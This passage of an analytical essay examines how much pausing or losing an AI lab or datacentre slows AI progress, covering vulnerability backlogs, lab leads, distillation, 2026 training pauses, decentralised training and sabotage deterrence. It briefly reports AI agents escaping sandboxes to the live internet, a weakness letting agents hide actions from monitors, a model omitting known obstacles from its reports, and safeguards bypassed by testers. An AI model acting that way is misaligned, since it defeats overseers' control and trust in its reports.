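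That percentage makes the project look worse than it was, because many findings were unconfirmed or minor. When security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated as serious, 90.6% were real flaws but only 62.4% were serious. Maintainers were more sceptical. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, received five reports from Mythos and confirmed one as a security flaw.

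The backlog was still too large to clear quickly. In May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed serious flaws to report on top of the 530, or 1,357 in all. Even if all 421 repairs on the dashboard had been to serious flaws, that is only about 84 a month, and fixing 1,357 at that rate would take 16 months. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones in cyber skills by roughly four to seven months. The restriction may therefore have given Mozilla enough time to make hundreds of repairs while leaving many volunteer projects exposed.

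In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier criticises Anthropic for withholding details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, since attackers could use them, but this doesn't explain why its totals don't match each other.

Defenders didn't always need the restricted model, Mythos Preview. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. Some of the repairs credited to Glasswing might therefore have happened without access to Mythos Preview.

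It is unclear how many software repairs the June suspension prompted. Anthropic had updated its list in bulk only twice, in May and about three months later, so the dates on the list don't show which repairs happened between 12 June and 1 July. The new classifier is the only repair that clearly resulted from the suspension. Anthropic might have been able to build it while Fable 5 remained on sale, especially if, as its tests suggest, the report exposed no capability that other models lacked.

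## How much would stopping one lab slow AI?

Suspending Fable 5 took the model away from its users, but Anthropic could keep building the next one. Stopping a whole lab would also stop its future models. As in the substitution model, a first estimate of the delay is the lab's lead over its best rival, in points, divided by the points of progress per year.

On the capability index compiled by Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

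| Date in 2026 | Leader | Best model from another lab | Gap | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 166 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic), 164 | 2 points | 7 weeks |
| 23 October | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), tied | The other of the two | None | None |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 174 | GPT-6 Astra, 169 | 5 points | 19 weeks |

The September scores come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the November scores come from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), *The Epoch Brief*, 11 November. Epoch AI raised Astra's score and changed its method between the two, so only scores from the same date are comparable. The new method gives Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1 and a 72% chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5, so the small lead in September was probably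 real and the October tie was only approximate.

The 19-week figure is probably too high. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, eight days after Fable 5.2 came out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that the comparison is imperfect, because Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. On Artificial Analysis's index, Fable 5.2 still led at its maximum setting, but the top models tied at 62 when Fable ran at a lower one, according to *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger thezvi. If Anthropic had closed on 10 November, the world would have waited about a week for a model of roughly the same standard.

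### How long does a leader stay in front?

Past changes in the lead provide a check on the estimate. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

The seven-week figure applies to individual models, and a lab can lead for longer by releasing a new model that beats its own. OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead on 12 September 2024, and its o1 replaced it on 17 December. No other lab passed them until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March 2025. OpenAI therefore led for more than six months, although each model led for less than four.

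When two labs keep overtaking each other, closing one delays AI progress by less than its lead suggests. Suppose each lab releases a model every 14 weeks, the releases fall seven weeks apart, and every release is exactly on Epoch AI's trend. If one lab closes, the frontier is unchanged during the weeks when the other would have led anyway. In the remaining weeks, it is seven weeks behind where it would have been. The average delay is three and a half weeks, and a third lab close behind would reduce it further.

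### What a single score can miss

In September, OpenAI led on the overall index, but Anthropic led in software engineering, with 167 points to Astra's 164. Stopping Anthropic that month would have left the top overall score unchanged and lowered the top software engineering score by three points. Software engineering skill matters for finding and exploiting software flaws.

A lab's lead in a dangerous skill can also be short. In April 2026, while Anthropic was restricting Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to everyone. It appeared to be about as good as Mythos at cyberattacks, or slightly worse, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests, but testers at the UK's AI Security Institute found a general way round them in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but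 the institute couldn't properly test the final version.

Some specialised models may never appear in a general ranking. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, and that the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox during testing. Nobody outside the labs can tell how far ahead it is without a comparable test of rivals' private models.

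Unreleased models could matter even more if they help build their successors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of this process, known as recursive self-improvement. If it doubled the leader's progress to 28 points a year while rivals stayed at 14, a five-point lead would grow to 19 points in a year. Stopping the leader would then delay the frontier by 16 months instead of four. If every lab's progress doubled, rivals would close a five-point gap with a stopped leader in half the time.

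So far the public record looks more like the second case. Fable 5.2 scored above the recent trend, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart caution that it is one data point, and OpenAI replied within days. However, a much stronger model that a lab kept hidden would not appear in this record.

### Where the staff and chips would go

If a lab closed for good, its rivals could hire its researchers and rent its chips. In an invented example, three labs have 30%, 35% and 35% of the chips used for frontier training. The first closes and the others divide its share equally. Each now has 50%, or 1.43 times as many chips as before. The compute used to train frontier models has been doubling about every six months, so the extra chips are worth

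6 × log₂(1.43) = 3.1 months

of normal growth in compute. That could more than cancel a seven-week loss, although chips are only one source of progress.

In practice the transfer would take time. Engineers would have to adapt their software to unfamiliar hardware, and a government that shut a lab for safety reasons might keep its datacentres idle. During a temporary pause, the lab keeps its staff and chips, so rivals gain much less, though they may still win some of its customers.

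### Do followers need a leader to copy?

Stopping the leader would have a larger effect if other labs depended on distillation, which means training their own models on the leader's outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them by MiniMax and about 150,000 by DeepSeek. The same month, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that people linked to DeepSeek had used third-party services to get round its access restrictions.

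In material published with their 2025 *Nature* paper, DeepSeek's researchers had already denied deliberately training the R1 model on OpenAI's outputs, but accepted that the web pages in its training data included some text from OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because they don't have the accusers' account records or the accused companies' training data. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with the companies they accuse.

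The R1 research shows how much a strong model can help train a weaker one. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and gets rewards for correct answers. The trained model solved 47% of the problems in a 2024 American school mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, it solved 72.6%, not far from R1's 79.8%.

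Copying works better for some skills than others. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up its style, but barely closed the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the examples didn't cover. Distillation therefore seems most useful when a developer can collect many good examples of a particular skill. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges would be far more examples than DeepSeek used in its experiment, while DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 would be less than a fifth of what it used. The counts don't show how useful the answers were.

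If Claude became unavailable, labs that train their own models on its outputs, a practice called distillation, could switch to GPT-6.2 Astra, which would be almost as useful. Stopping one leading lab would therefore slow these followers less than protecting the outputs of all the leading models. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI says it strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for GPT-6.2. Even blocking distillation completely would mainly widen the gap between the leaders and their followers, because a lab can't take the lead just by copying the leader.

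### What happened when labs paused in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its own training twice in 2026. In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it halted part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, resuming on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

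OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They succeeded in several ways and reached the live internet. The exercise exposed a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool used in much web software, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, separately described a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

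OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* attributes the decision to safety concerns. thezvi's *AI #188* attributes it to alignment failures, meaning the model did not reliably do what its developers intended. OpenAI still launched a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Customers waited at most seven weeks longer than planned for a new flagship.

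That time did not clearly produce a more trustworthy model. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra would be a more relevant comparison, and it may have been worse than either.

For several weeks in the summer, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments, which are simulated tasks where a model learns by trial and error. Other training continued, so the pause did not test what happens when a whole lab stops.

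OpenAI's rivals did not visibly slow down. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, during OpenAI's pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon in the week that GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation became public. But both companies must have done most of the work on those models beforehand, so the dates aren't evidence of how they reacted. Any effect on progress would also have been too small to detect. At 14 points a year, 11 days of progress comes to 0.4 points, while the 90% margin of error on the score of one earlier model, OpenAI's o3, spans about three points.

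### Would a careful lab make things worse by pausing?

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause development on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. The new policy doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing when it lacks a significant lead. Leads often last only weeks, so that exception could apply much of the time.

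Amodei defended a similar view in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He does want companies to slow down, and says they should take the time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it. His September essay proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees.
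2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, allowing for the difficulty of checking compliance.

Amodei hopes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. A year is more than seven times the median lead of seven weeks, so one lab could not provide that much time by stopping unless the others slowed down too.

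Whether a pause by one lab helps an authoritarian rival depends on who is in second place, and when an American lab stops, the immediate beneficiary is usually another American lab. Estimates of how far China trails differ. In March 2026 the best American model led China's by 2.7%, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, considers China too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the West's lead. The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the closed frontier in December. If China trails by three months, an 11-day pause by one company would not threaten the American lead, but a year-long pause by every American lab could end it.

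The argument also assumes that the lab that pauses is more careful than the ones that continue. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 gives this assumption some support, because the model's attack skills were close to those Anthropic was holding back. The assumption fits OpenAI's September pause less well. OpenAI paused because its own agents had repeatedly got past its controls, and the pause removed that danger whether or not Anthropic and Google kept training.

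A lone pause reduces total risk if

*p* > *q*,

where *p* is the monthly risk that the lab removes by stopping and *q* is the increase in its rivals' monthly risk because it stopped. Suppose a lab has a 2% chance each month of causing a serious accident. If its pause leads rivals to cut corners and raises their combined risk from 3% to 4%, total risk still falls by about one percentage point a month. If their risk rises to 6%, the pause does harm. The rivals' original 3% doesn't affect the result, because they would have run that risk anyway. No one has measured *q*. For a pause of a few days it is probably small, since rivals have little time to change their plans.

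The calculation leaves out the possibility that other labs follow the example. Amodei says this happens through recruitment. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and he claims those companies then take more interest in the practice. He has an obvious motive to believe this, but events after his September essay offer some support. Anthropic committed itself to outside evaluators without waiting for other labs, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. thezvi notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI had announced some form of access for outside evaluators by early December.

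That is fairly good evidence that one company can get others to adopt a practice that requires little sacrifice. It is weaker evidence that a pause would spread, because a company can admit evaluators without giving up its competitive position. Altman also endorsed slowing down in principle, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan.

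Amodei accepts that a lab leading the field has more influence over other companies' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and could set much the same example from second place. This objection is serious if followers copy a leader's speed more readily than its caution. For example, OpenAI matched the capability with GPT-5.5 but released it without adopting the same restriction.

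Critics also question who should decide the pace of AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. An agreement that limited everyone's progress could preserve the leader's advantage. This is a reason for someone other than the leader to write the rules, but it doesn't show that slowing down would be a mistake.

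Agreement also faces legal and political obstacles. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally challenging and would need government support. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. But later that month, the White House's voluntary accord allowed the labs to meet and agree on safety standards. In November, Amodei proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

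A speed limit needs a measure of speed. OpenAI has published one candidate, the perplexity of its base models, which are models that have been through only the first stage of training. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability given to each correct next word).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better prediction lowers that number. Evaluators inside a lab could measure perplexity before a model's release, which would partly solve the problem of hidden progress. But the result depends on which text they use, and a base model's score doesn't reflect later gains from reinforcement learning, so a lab could stay within a limit on perplexity while its finished models improved quickly.

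## Would losing one datacentre matter if training can be spread out?

A lab that loses a datacentre to a fire, a long power cut or a government order still has its staff and methods, and usually its models. Depending on what the site was doing, the loss could delay the next model by interrupting a training run, or narrow access to existing models by leaving the lab with too few chips to serve its users. It could lower the best capability in existence only if it destroyed a model's weights.

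### An interrupted training run

Training runs are routinely interrupted. In conventional training, thousands of chips complete each step together, and none can start the next until all have finished, so one faulty chip holds up the rest. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours.

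Meta could resume each time because it had saved checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at one moment, together with the other numbers that the training method needs to carry on. After a failure, engineers replace the faulty part, load the latest checkpoint and repeat the work done since. On average,

time lost = half the interval between checkpoints + time to restart.

If a training run saved a checkpoint every hour and took 15 minutes to restart (both invented values), each interruption would waste 45 minutes on average, and 419 interruptions would waste 13 days. Saving every ten minutes and restarting in five would reduce the total to about three days.

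The formula also applies to the loss of a whole datacentre, as long as the lab keeps its checkpoints at another site. To restart, the lab must find enough chips elsewhere, which is hard for a frontier run. If it copies a checkpoint to another site once a day and needs three weeks to free up chips, it loses those three weeks plus, on average, half a day of work. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, three weeks of progress is 0.8 points. The frontier would be set back that much only if no rival was about to take the lead.

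### Fewer chips for users

A lab that serves millions of people usually runs the same model at several sites, and software sends each request to a site with free chips. If one site fails, the software can send its requests to the others, provided they have enough free chips.

Suppose a lab has five equal sites, each 70% busy. Demand is 3.5 sites' worth, so if one site fails, the other four can handle it by running at 88% of capacity. If all five were 90% busy, demand would be 4.5 sites' worth, and about 11% of requests would go unanswered after the failure. The lab could limit free accounts, move some customers to a smaller model or rent chips from another company. Users would notice, but the original model would be as capable as before.

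### Destroyed weights

A lab loses a model for good only if it loses every copy. A model in public use has a copy at each site that runs it. A 100-gigabit-per-second link can transfer the 5.6-terabyte version of Kimi K3 in seven and a half minutes. A full checkpoint is several times larger, but copying it still takes far less time than training the model again.

If each copy has a chance *p* of being lost in a year and the losses are independent, the chance of losing all *n* copies that year is *pⁿ*. For three copies with a 1% chance each, that is one in a million. But the losses may not be independent, because a mistaken command that deletes one copy may delete the others too.

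Labs also have a reason to keep few copies of an unreleased model, since they have to guard each one against theft. The most capable models may therefore have fewer backups than older ones. Even if a lab lost every copy, its researchers would still know how they had made the model, and could probably train it again faster because they wouldn't need to repeat all the experiments that led to it.

### How much computing is in one place?

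In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI datacentre, with a power capacity of about 946 megawatts. Its share of the world's AI computing has to be estimated, because the available total is given in chips, not megawatts.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the world's AI chips were equivalent to 15.7 million Nvidia H100s in December 2025. Anthropic's New Carlisle site, one of the largest at the time, had the equivalent of about 300,000, or less than 2% of the total. The article's figures for a Microsoft site in Atlanta imply about 500,000, or 3%.

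If each H100's worth of computing needs one kilowatt, including cooling, Colossus 2 could run the equivalent of 946,000 H100s, or 6% of the December total. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the true share could be higher, but the world's stock of chips has also grown since December.

One way to judge such a loss is to ask how long normal growth would take to replace it. If computing capacity doubles every six months and a fraction *s* disappears,

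delay = 6 × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − *s*)) months.

Losing a datacentre with 6% of the world's computing capacity would set global capacity back by 16 days of growth, but it would set the owner back much further. A company with half its chips at that site would lose six months of growth unless it could rent replacements. The site could be a chokepoint for that lab even if the rest of the industry could easily do without it.

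### Why training needs fast links

Spreading a training run over several sites could protect it from the loss of one, but the chips have to communicate. In data parallelism, a common method, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes different text. Each group calculates how the weights should change, and the groups then average their changes to keep the copies identical. Chips normally do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

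Datacentres have special networks for traffic between chips. Avraham and colleagues give speeds of hundreds of gigabytes a second between chips in the same server and tens of gigabytes a second between servers. An internet connection may carry only hundreds of megabits a second, which is roughly tens of megabytes.

Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters and a site has to send two bytes for each. That is 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits, which takes 160 seconds to send at 1 gigabit a second. If each training step takes 10 seconds and the site sends its changes after every step, it spends 160 of every 170 seconds waiting and wastes 94% of its time. If it sends them every 500 steps, it works for 5,000 seconds and waits for 160, so it wastes only 3%. In general,

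share of time wasted = *s* ÷ (*s* + *Hc*),

where *s* is the sending time, *c* is the time for one step and *H* is the number of steps between exchanges. The example leaves out the time needed to receive other sites' changes. On an ordinary home connection the waiting would be absurd. Epoch AI calculates that exchanging changes after every step at 60 megabits a second would stretch the training of DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, to 5,000 years.

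### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Exchanging changes less often creates a new difficulty, because sites that train separately for 500 steps end up with different models. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a way to combine them. The name is short for Distributed Low-Communication training, and the researchers worked at Google DeepMind. The method repeats these steps:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the training text.
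2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps, such as 500.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with, which gives its total change.
4. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
5. They use the average to update the shared weights, and every site starts the next round from the result.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00. After 500 steps it has reached 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at another. The average drop is 0.08, so a simple update would set the shared weight to 0.92. DiLoCo also uses momentum, which carries forward part of the change from earlier rounds. If the weight has been falling for several rounds, momentum pushes it a little below 0.92.

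In the main experiment, eight copies of a 150-million-parameter model trained this way reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower is better). Conventional training with the same amount of text and computation reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as often. Perplexity was 2.9% worse with 1,000 training steps between exchanges than with 50.

The largest model that Douillard and colleagues tested had 400 million parameters, and Kimi K3 has 7,000 times as many. Later research, which Epoch AI reviews, found that DiLoCo becomes less efficient with more sites. Going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computation. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single datacentre to get the same result. Nobody has tried DiLoCo with that many sites, so this is only a rough estimate.

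### When a company links its own sites

Large companies already train models across several of their own datacentres. Kryś and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, though neither company has published the distances between its sites. Companies spread training out mainly to get enough electricity. The largest training runs in 2025 needed well over 100 megawatts, and forecasts for 2030 reached 5 gigawatts or more, which is hard to obtain in one place.

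Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run spread across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. The article calls this decentralised, but one company would control all the sites, so it is distributed training in the sense used here. It also predicts that developers will build single sites of several gigawatts first. Single sites have so far grown in line with that prediction. The article puts xAI's original Colossus at 350 megawatts, just over a third of the capacity of Colossus 2.

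Spreading a training run across several sites makes it more robust only if the remaining sites can carry on when one is lost. If ten sites have to finish every step together and each works 99% of the time, all ten are working only about 90% of the time, so the run would stop more often than it would at a single site. If the other sites can carry on, losing one of ten equal sites on the first day would turn a 90-day run into a 100-day run.

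A newer version of DiLoCo aims to do this by letting sites work at their own pace. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) tested it on a model with 5 billion parameters under simulated hardware failures. One test used the failure rate of 1.2 million chips that each break down once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds. Decoupled DiLoCo spent more of its time on useful training than a conventional method that could also adjust to lost chips. The finished models were about equally good, and Decoupled DiLoCo needed roughly a hundredth of the bandwidth.

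*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a larger trial, in which a 12-billion-parameter model was trained across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The result matched training in a single datacentre. If one site fails under this method, the run loses only that site's work in the current round. This is good evidence that the approach works for small and medium-sized models. It is uncertain how well a frontier run would survive the loss of a site, because frontier models are far larger and the failures in the 5-billion-parameter test were simulated.

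Linking datacentres protects a company against losing one of them, but not against an order to stop. The US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 with one letter, regardless of how many datacentres were running the model.

### Models trained over the internet

Decentralised training would remove the need for a single company as well as a single site. Several groups have now trained language models on chips that belong to many different owners.

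The usual estimate of the computation in such a run is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens.

For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to calculate how the parameter should change. The table compares four training runs with the largest training compute estimate for a frontier model as of September 2025, about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4.

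| Run | Report | Parameters | Tokens | Participants | Operations | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | December 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 30 providers, up to 14 servers at once | 6.0 × 10²² | 8,300 times as many |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 times as many |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70, about 17 at a time | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,100 times as many |
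| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 machines | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 times as many |

The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative and more than a year old. If frontier training compute has kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run by September 2026 would have used about 5,000 times as many operations as Covenant-72B's training run.

INTELLECT-1 was trained using DiLoCo on servers across three continents. The servers worked separately for about 38 minutes before exchanging changes (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*). The servers spent 83% of their time computing when the run spanned continents and 96% when it used only American sites. Each server sent a signal every two seconds, and the system dropped any server that sent none for six seconds. A new server had to download the current model from another participant, which took 30 to 60 minutes.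 The team paused the other servers during the download because letting them continue caused small, temporary errors when new servers joined.

INTELLECT-1 scored only 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Epoch AI puts it level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from about the same time trained with a similar amount of computation. INTELLECT-1 was therefore weak for its size but ordinary for the computation used to train it.

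Consilience 40B shows that more computation doesn't guarantee a better model. It used almost five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 but scored 24.2% on the same test, slightly below random guessing. Its developer, Nous Research, said the run proved that training over the internet was possible at this size. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, the company says it is moving "from provability to performance" by training several models in parallel.

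### The largest run so far

Covenant-72B is the strongest of the four. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, let people join without approval but expected each participant to supply a server with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which few individuals own. A program tested each participant's changes on samples of text, ranked them and left out those that looked poor or copied. On average, 24.4 participants submitted changes in each round and 16.9 had theirs accepted. The system kept more participants than it needed so that a spare could take over when somebody left.

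Participants sent only the largest changes, at low precision, and saved the rest for later rounds. This cut traffic by a factor of more than 146. They computed for 20 minutes between exchanges. According to Lidin and colleagues, each exchange took an average of 70 seconds, so participants spent 94.5% of their time computing.

The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the connection speeds in the same report. The compressed changes to 72 billion parameters take up about 2 gigabytes. Uploading that much at the stated limit of 110 megabits a second would take more than two minutes, before downloading anybody else's changes. The servers may have had faster connections than reported.

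Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained in an ordinary datacentre with nearly twice as much computation. The comparison is encouraging but not very strict, because LLaMA 2 dates from 2023 and better training text since then could have made up for losses caused by slow connections. After further training as a chatbot, Covenant-72B beat K2, a datacentre-trained model of similar size, on a harder mathematics test but lost to it on school-level word problems, by 63.9% to 79.0%. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark judges in his newsletter, *ImportAI 449* (2026), that users would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

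### Training on home computers

Pluralis-8B was a smaller model, but its developers had the harder aim of using consumer graphics chips, most of which have too little memory to train a whole model of this size. They therefore divided the model's layers into seven stages and gave each machine only one. A piece of text passed through one machine at each stage, and compression reduced the data moving between stages about a hundredfold.

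Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, with a departure about every 95 minutes. The run kept its speed throughout, whereas each interruption to Llama 3's training had stopped thousands of chips. Avraham and colleagues report that the model learned almost as well as a version they trained conventionally, which is a fairer comparison than the one between Covenant-72B and LLaMA 2. However, the pooled chips processed only 63% as much text as datacentre chips with the same total computing power.

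All of these runs relied on central services. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged model updates through Cloudflare's storage service, and the validation program chose whose work to include. INTELLECT-1 used a master server to track who was present. Pluralis ran the service that admitted machines to its run and used its own servers to save checkpoints. Dozens of participants could leave without much effect, but losing one of these services could have halted training, at least until somebody replaced it.

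Decentralised methods may suit later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, better than earlier ones. In reinforcement learning, participants can spend most of their time generating attempts at problems, which needs little communication. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to an existing model with 32 billion parameters, using computers around the world. According to Kryś and colleagues, later tests suggested that the trained model was worse than the original. They caution that the cause may be this kind of reinforcement learning in general rather than decentralisation.

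### Could decentralised runs catch up?

Epoch AI reports that the computation used in the largest decentralised training runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

The latest decentralised runs have grown more slowly. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, and its report came out 15 months later. That is growth of about fivefold a year, the same as at the frontier, so at that rate the gap would never close. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, but much of the earlier growth came from starting with very small runs.

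Epoch AI may also have overestimated the speed of the network that trained Covenant-72B. It put the speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about 300 times slower than a frontier datacentre. But during the run, each participant processed 30 batches of about 393,000 tokens every 20 minutes. Twenty participants working at that rate perform about 8.5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, a tenth of Epoch AI's figure. The datacentre would be about 3,500 times faster than the network at that speed.

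The bigger obstacle is finding enough chips. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to medical research, is the largest effort of this kind so far. At its peak speed, 100 days of work would be about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, one twenty-fifth of the Grok 4 estimate. Bitcoin participants, hoping to profit, have bought about $30 billion of equipment. The same money could buy enough AI chips to train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised training could keep growing quickly for three to six years but is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

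Bitcoin's participants earn money directly from the network, but nobody has yet shown that a jointly trained model can earn enough to support investment on that scale. Large companies can also adopt any technique that makes decentralised training more efficient, as Kryś and colleagues point out, and they would still have far more chips.

A decentralised model can make regulation harder even if it doesn't lead the field. If a government persuaded every company to stop publishing weights, volunteers might still train and release a model several years behind the leading ones. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that training spread over many places could undermine rules based on computing power unless governments redesign them.

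### Threats to sabotage AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that AI's dependence on large datacentres offers a way to stop countries racing to build dangerous AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a country close to building AI far more capable than people would threaten its rivals, because it could dominate them if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, through covert interference or, in the extreme case, attacks on datacentres. If every government expects this response, none should make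 an all-out attempt. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because neither would survive a war. It also recommends that governments make the steps of escalation clear in advance and build datacentres away from cities.

Critics doubt that the threat would work against a project spread over many sites. In the earlier example, if the run can continue after losing one of its ten sites, the 90-day project finishes ten days late. To double the project's length, a rival would have to disable five sites on the first day. Copies of the weights elsewhere would also let the project resume from where it stopped.

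Dispersal makes the second objection, escalation, more serious. A government that wants a long delay would have to cause more damage, which makes the other side more likely to treat the attack as the start of a war. The same datacentres may also serve hospitals, banks or the armed forces. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence rests on a promise to retaliate after an attack, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. A government would therefore have to act on uncertain intelligence about how close the rival was.

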